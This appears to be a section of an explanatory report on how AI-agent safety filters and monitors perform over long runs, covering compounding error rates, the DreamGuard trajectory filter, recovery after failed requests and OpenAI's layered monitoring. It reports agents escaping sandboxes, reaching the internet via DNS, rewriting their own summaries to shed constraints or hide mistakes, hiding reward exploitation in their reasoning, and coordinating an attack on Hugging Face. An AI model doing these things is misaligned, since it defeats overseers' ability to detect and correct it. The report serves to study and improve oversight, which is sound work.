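A designer can reduce the number of prompts about irreversible actions without raising the threshold for blocking them. The filter can block an action at a low probability of harm and let the agent look for a reversible alternative, such as archiving a branch before deleting it. The filter then needs to prompt the user only when no such alternative exists.

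## Does a filter stay reliable over long sequences of actions?

A filter that rarely misjudges a single action can still make several mistakes over a long sequence, because each action is another chance to be wrong. Long sequences also allow harms that are hard to see in any one action, so some developers score the whole trajectory or keep monitoring the agent after its actions have run.

### How errors add up

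If a filter has probability q of making an error on each action, and the errors are independent, its chance of making at least one error in n actions is:

P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Claude Code's filter had a false-alarm rate of 0.4% at launch. At that rate, a run of 200 harmless actions has about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm.

| Harmless actions reviewed | Expected false alarms | Chance of at least one |
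|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2 | 18% |
| 200 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 500 | 2 | 87% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 98% |

Only actions that the filter reviews count towards n, so a run with many file edits may take far more than 200 steps to reach 200 reviews. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 200 reviews below 5%, the filter would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.026%, or one in 3,900.

The same formula applies to misses. If the filter misses 17% of harmful actions, an agent that makes five harmful attempts has about a 61% chance of getting at least one past it. The confidence interval for the miss rate is 9% to 30%, so that chance could be anywhere from 38% to 83%.

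### When errors aren't independent

Real errors tend to come in groups, for example when the filter lacks a fact about the user's systems. If false alarms always came in groups of four, a run of 200 harmless actions would still average 0.8 false alarms, but its chance of having any would drop from 55% to about 18%. Fewer runs would be affected, but each affected run would have more false alarms. When a user is present, Claude Code pauses after three false alarms in a row, which would almost never happen with independent errors but could happen often with grouped ones.

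Grouping has a similar effect on misses. Suppose an agent repeats one harmful command five times and the filter always gives the same answer. The chance that the command passes at least once is then 17%, compared with 61% if the filter's errors were independent. However, a command that passes once will pass all five times. If a filter instead misses 4% of harmful actions in half of all runs and 30% in the other half, its average miss rate is still 17%, and the chance that at least one of five attempts in a run passes is 51%.

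An agent that changes its approach after each denial can instead raise the risk. If its chance of getting past the filter rises by five percentage points with every attempt, from 17% on the first to 37% on the fifth, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 80%. Agents built for long tasks may be especially likely to keep trying. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that OpenAI trained one model to work for long periods without giving up, and that the model also persisted in trying to escape its sandbox.

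The independent figures of 55% and 61% are therefore only a starting point. Anthropic's published rates are averages over many sessions, so they don't show how errors are distributed within a run.

### Harms that no single step reveals

In an example from Lin and colleagues, an agent finds an internal file, moves it into a workspace folder, and later creates a public link. Each step looks routine, but together they expose confidential data. To catch this at the last step, a filter has to relate the public link to the agent's earlier actions. Claude Code's filter receives the earlier tool calls but usually not their results, so its input may show that the agent opened a file but not that the file held customers' addresses.

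Permission can also expire. Suppose a user lets an agent restart a server while a website is closed for maintenance. Two hours later, the site has reopened and the agent issues the same command. A filter that reads only the command and the user's message will approve it again, because neither has changed. The filter would also need input showing that the maintenance had ended.

An agent can also drift gradually from its original goal. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks, lists this drift among the typical failures. For example, a user might ask an agent to speed up a slow set of software tests. The agent shortens some tests, then skips the slowest, then removes the rule that code must pass the tests before release. Each change goes only slightly further than the last. A filter that compared each action with the previous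 one might allow all three, while comparing the third with the user's request would give good reason to stop it.

That comparison requires the user's original request, which the filter may no longer have. Chen and colleagues distinguish the length of a task from the amount of text a model can read at once. Software can carry an agent through a task longer than the model's limit by summarising or discarding earlier material, at some risk to accuracy. Both the agent and the filter can lose a user's instruction, such as "don't push", this way.

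The agent may also write the summary itself, and it can write a misleading one. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that altered the summaries it used to continue its work, in order to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 instances of this. In a separate case during training, GPT-5.6 Sol altered summaries to hide mistakes or misbehaviour. A filter that used these summaries would be relying on the agent's own account, which Anthropic deliberately withholds from its filter.

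A filter can also miss harm when agents pass work to each other. If one agent collects passwords and another uses them, a filter that follows only one of them covers half of what happened. Agents can coordinate through unofficial channels. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a several-day attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. ITPro describes another case in which agents working together exchanged files through a public website, although their task required them to use only local files.

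### How DreamGuard scores a trajectory

DreamGuard, which Lin and colleagues released in August 2026, is a filter designed for risks that build up over several steps. Before each action, it updates a compact record of the run and predicts how the action would change that record.

1. A general language model, Qwen3-4B, converts the task, the agent's latest observation and the proposed action into lists of 2,560 numbers.
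2. A small recurrent network, a type of model that updates its memory at every step, combines these numbers with its memory of the run so far. The memory has a fixed size, so the work per check doesn't grow as the run gets longer.
3. The network predicts what its memory would contain after the proposed action. Lin and colleagues call this part a world model, although it predicts lists of numbers and not a readable description of the future.
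4. Two classifiers score the prediction. One estimates whether the action would cause harm immediately, and the other estimates whether the run is heading towards harm.

The researchers first trained DreamGuard's network to predict what the agent would observe next, then trained it on labelled runs to recognise harm. The second classifier's training target is 1 for a harmful action and the step just before it, about 0.51 two steps before, about 0.26 three steps before, and zero for anything earlier. DreamGuard therefore learns to predict harm up to about three steps ahead.

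One weak warning sign means little, so DreamGuard combines the second score over time. It keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent steps, and a plain average over the last few steps. It then merges both averages with the immediate-harm score. Leaving out the adjustable weights, the formula is:

S = 1 − (1 − h)(1 − a)(1 − w)

Here h is the immediate-harm score, a is the running average, w is the recent average and S is the combined score. Three moderate values can produce a high S. For example, if h is 0.3 and a and w are both 0.4, S is about 0.75. DreamGuard blocks an action if h passes one threshold and holds it if S passes another.

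Lin and colleagues set the thresholds with a method like Ray's, but they use complete safe runs instead of known harmful actions. For each run, they take the highest value that S reaches at any step. With n safe runs and a target of α for the share that raise an alarm, the threshold is the k-th lowest of these values:

k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 safe runs and a target of 5%, the threshold is the 95th lowest value, so only four of the runs go above it. This method limits false alarms per run instead of per action, so it accounts for how they add up over a run. But it works only if later runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold, including in length. A run ten times as long has many more chances to reach a high score.

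### DreamGuard's results

The researchers trained DreamGuard on part of SafetyDrift, a dataset in which risk builds up over several steps, and tested it on the rest. They then used the same thresholds on three other datasets, where most harms are immediate. A run counts as caught if DreamGuard intervenes at any step.

| Dataset | Harmful runs caught | Safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% |
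| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard intervened before the first harmful action in 96.3% of the harmful runs, on average 3.6 steps ahead. The test was probably very small, because the percentages fit about 27 harmful and 27 safe runs, with one miss and one false alarm. With so few runs, the true share caught could be anywhere from about 82% to 99%. The timing figures for two rival filters, both 87.1%, fit 27 of 31 runs, so the filters may not all have been tested on the same runs.

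The timing measure gives full credit for any alarm before the harmful step, even if nothing had gone wrong yet, so a filter that stopped every run at the first step would score very well. This is less of a concern on SafetyDrift, where the false-alarm rate was low, than on AgentDojo, where DreamGuard flagged 29.4% of the safe runs. Another filter, AgentDoG-1.5, caught almost the same share of AgentDojo's harmful runs as DreamGuard (76.6%) but flagged 19.6% of the safe ones.

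The filter's memory mainly prevents false alarms. On ASSE-Security, a version without memory caught every harmful run but flagged 73.7% of the safe ones. Removing only the classifier for future risk raised the false-alarm rate from 9.8% to 24.9% and the share of harmful runs caught from 77.2% to 83.4%. Information about earlier steps seems to help the filter avoid flagging steps that look odd but are harmless.

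DreamGuard takes about 0.025 seconds per check, so checking a run of 200 actions would take about five seconds. GuardAgent, which has a language model reason about each action, would take about 21 minutes for the same run.

The researchers also put DreamGuard between a live agent and simulated tools, using 100 cases from ASSE-Security, 48 of them unsafe. Without a filter, 9 of the unsafe cases ended safely, compared with 35 with DreamGuard and 32 with TS-Guard, the next best filter. The agent was equally useful with either filter. The researchers set the alarm threshold to tolerate false alarms on 60% of the safe runs used to choose it, and they stopped every run after six steps. The results are promising for short sequences, but they don't show how DreamGuard would perform over several hundred actions.

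### What the agent does after a block

Many tests stop when the filter blocks a harmful action and count the case as a success. In real use, the agent keeps going, and a block can leave a job half done. If an agent has taken the old version of a website offline and the filter then stops it from publishing the new one, the site stays down.

*Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (Retinraj, 2026) stud​ies a closely related problem, how an agent recovers after a request times out. Suppose a user asks an agent to send one invoice and the connection fails. The invoice may have gone out or still be on its way, or the service may never have received it. Trying again could send a duplicate, but doing nothing could leave the task undone. The error message may also contain planted advice to send the invoice to a different address. In most of the paper's trials, no filter blocked the agent, so the results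 apply only partly to blocked actions.

Retinraj separately records what the agent proposed, what the surrounding software allowed, and what took effect. In 12 recorded runs, the agent appeared to complete the task 10 times when the test checked only whether the requested item existed at the end, but a check of the full record reduced that number to 8.

Two OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, then tried to recover from failed requests to simulated services. When the first request had never gone through, they completed the task correctly in only 39 of 576 trials. In the others, they caused no harm but left the task undone. They apparently avoided retrying because the instructions called for exactly one invoice, ticket or payment. When Retinraj explained that "exactly one" meant one final result, not one attempt, and added a retry procedure, they succeeded in all 576 trials. A test that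 counted only harmful effects would have given both sets of instructions a perfect score.

A filter can look equally good if the agent gives up after every false alarm. It can also get credit for preventing harm that was never going to happen. The models in Retinraj's later tests never proposed a harmful action, even when the error messages contained stronger attacks, so Retinraj doesn't credit any of the safeguards with preventing harm.

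The experiment also shows that a filter's approval can be reasonable at the time and still lead to harm. One safeguard allows a retry only after a status check finds no trace of the original request. In one simulated service, the status was out of date and the original request was still waiting. The safeguard would allow the retry, both requests would go through, and the customer would pay twice. A test that ended at the approval would miss the second payment.

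### OpenAI's layered monitoring

Besides filtering individual actions, OpenAI monitors its agents while they work. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026), the aim is to let people intervene before an incident gets worse. The system has four layers, and the later ones use more computing power on fewer cases.

| Layer | What does the checking | What it examines |
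|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes | The model's internal activity |
| 1 | A reviewing model | The agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use |
| 2 | An investigating agent | The agent's available transcripts, including earlier parts of a long run |
| 3 | An automated investigation | Network logs, other system records and past incidents |

OpenAI tunes the probes to catch as much as possible, accepting more false alarms. It also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag, NDTV Profit reports. Activity from the reinforcement learning of its most advanced models and from its staff's use of Codex skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewing model.

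The 5% sample is more useful for estimating how much the probes miss than for catching any particular incident. If the reviewing model finds three harmful cases in the sample, the probes probably missed about 60, assuming the reviewing model recognises every harmful case it sees. A single missed event has only a 5% chance of being sampled, while an incident made up of 20 events, each sampled independently, has a 64% chance of appearing at least once.

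The reviewing model checks advanced training runs and internal Codex use at the end of each agent turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. The second check matters for long runs because it happens just before the agent loses the original details. OpenAI is also moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, since a turn can last a long time.

If the reviewing model flags something, the investigating agent reconstructs the sequence of events. It can read transcripts from before a summary and run code in an isolated environment. The last layer, which OpenAI uses for sensitive work, compares the transcript with evidence from outside the conversation. For example, network logs can reveal a connection to an outside server when the transcript mentions only local files.

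As in Claude Code's two-stage filter, each layer can dismiss harmful cases that the previous one caught. If the probes caught 95% of harmful activity and the next two layers each confirmed 90% of the harmful cases they received, the three layers together would catch only 77%. These numbers are invented, because Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) points out that OpenAI hasn't published its detection rates. But a long incident gives the monitor several chances to detect it. Even a 20% chance of detection per check would rise to 89% over ten independent checks. The checks may not be independent, though, because an error that makes the monitor miss the harm in the first check may recur in the next nine.

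False alarms also limit how quickly people can respond. According to Diario TI, only alerts from the training of the most advanced models can wake someone at any hour. Alerts from most other work reach people during working hours, and OpenAI has switched off these notifications for internal Codex use. Some critical alerts can pause the agent's work automatically. OpenAI is also working on a way to pause the activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes.

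Monitoring can make future models harder to monitor if developers penalise models in training for what the monitor flags. OpenAI has observed agents that kept exploiting flaws in their training tasks while hiding this in their written reasoning. NDTV Profit reports that when a monitor flags behaviour during training, the company therefore leaves the model's reward unchanged and keeps the example in the training data. This reduces the incentive for the model to learn to conceal its intentions.

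The Straits Times reports in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* that outside evaluators found gaps in an earlier version of the system. OpenAI combines monitoring with sandboxes, safeguards that block actions, and work on the models' own behaviour, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

### The Hugging Face replay

OpenAI tested the expanded system by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in the real incident, Business Today reports.

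The result shows that the new monitors can recognise this incident and that early detection could have made a large difference. It is weaker evidence about future incidents, because OpenAI already knew about the incident when it expanded the system. A company can improve its monitors to catch a known attack without making them much better at catching an unfamiliar one. Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of the replay.

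A replay also doesn't test what happens after an alert. During the real attack, OpenAI's monitors for this kind of behaviour weren't running on the evaluations where the attack began. Even with today's monitors, an alert from such an evaluation might not be read until working hours. If an alert on Friday evening went unread until Monday, the 30-hour lead would be lost unless the system had paused the agents automatically.

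A case from September is better evidence because it happened during live training. A model used DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused the reinforcement learning of its most advanced models while it strengthened the isolation. But this is one success that the company chose to report, and the number of similar cases its monitors missed is unknown.

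Eighteen minutes is fast enough to interrupt an attack that takes days, but it would have been too slow to stop the nine-second deletion of the PocketOS database.

### How to test long runs

A test of long runs should first record whether any harm occurred in each run and whether the agent finished its task. But Chen and colleagues found, across the research they surveyed, that a single pass or fail captures less of what happened as runs get longer. Two runs of 500 actions can both end in a leak even if the filter missed one harmful action in the first and thirty in the second. Retinraj's separate records of proposals, decisions and effects would show the difference.

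Time to detection is the delay between the first harmful action and the first correct alert. If a product relies on people to respond, the delay before someone acts on the alert also matters. An average over detected incidents can be misleading because it leaves out the missed ones. A monitor that detects five of ten incidents, each within two minutes, has a better average than one that detects all ten after about 20 minutes, even though the first misses half of the incidents. Reporting what share of all incidents was detected within one minute, 15 minutes and an hour would show this difference, because missed incidents stay in the total.

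It can also be unclear which step in a run is the first harmful one. When two people independently marked that step in the runs that Lin and colleagues used, they chose exactly the same one 80% to 88% of the time, depending on the dataset. A monitor that appears to be one step late may therefore have flagged a step that another person would mark as the first harmful one.

False alarms per hour show how much work a filter or monitor creates for people, which a rate per action doesn't:

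false alarms per hour = false-alarm rate × harmless actions reviewed per hour × number of agents

At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent with 120 reviewed actions an hour would trigger about one false alarm every two hours. Ten such agents would trigger nearly five an hour. If one person receives all the alerts, their attention may decline over the session even though the filter's accuracy stays the same.

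Developers should also report results separately for short and long runs, such as those with up to 50 reviewed actions, 51 to 200, and more than 200. The share of runs with a false alarm will rise with length even if the filter never gets worse, so developers also need to compare the error rate per action early and late in the same runs. If the rate stays at 0.4% but far fewer than 55% of 200-action runs contain a false alarm, the share expected if errors were independent, then the errors are concentrated in some runs. If the rate rises, the filter may no longer be applying the request correctly, or it may be less accurate on longer records.

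Comparing long runs with short ones can be misleading. A filter that stops suspicious runs makes them short, so the long runs are mostly those in which it flagged nothing, and they may look safer for that reason alone. A developer can avoid this bias by running the filter on complete recorded trajectories, where it gives verdicts but doesn't stop anything. Live runs are still necessary to show how agents respond to blocks.

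Some test runs should contain kinds of incidents that the developer has never used to improve the filter. Past incidents are still worth including, because a filter that misses them has an obvious weakness. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a similar combination for the company's models, with fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and auditors who search for failures.
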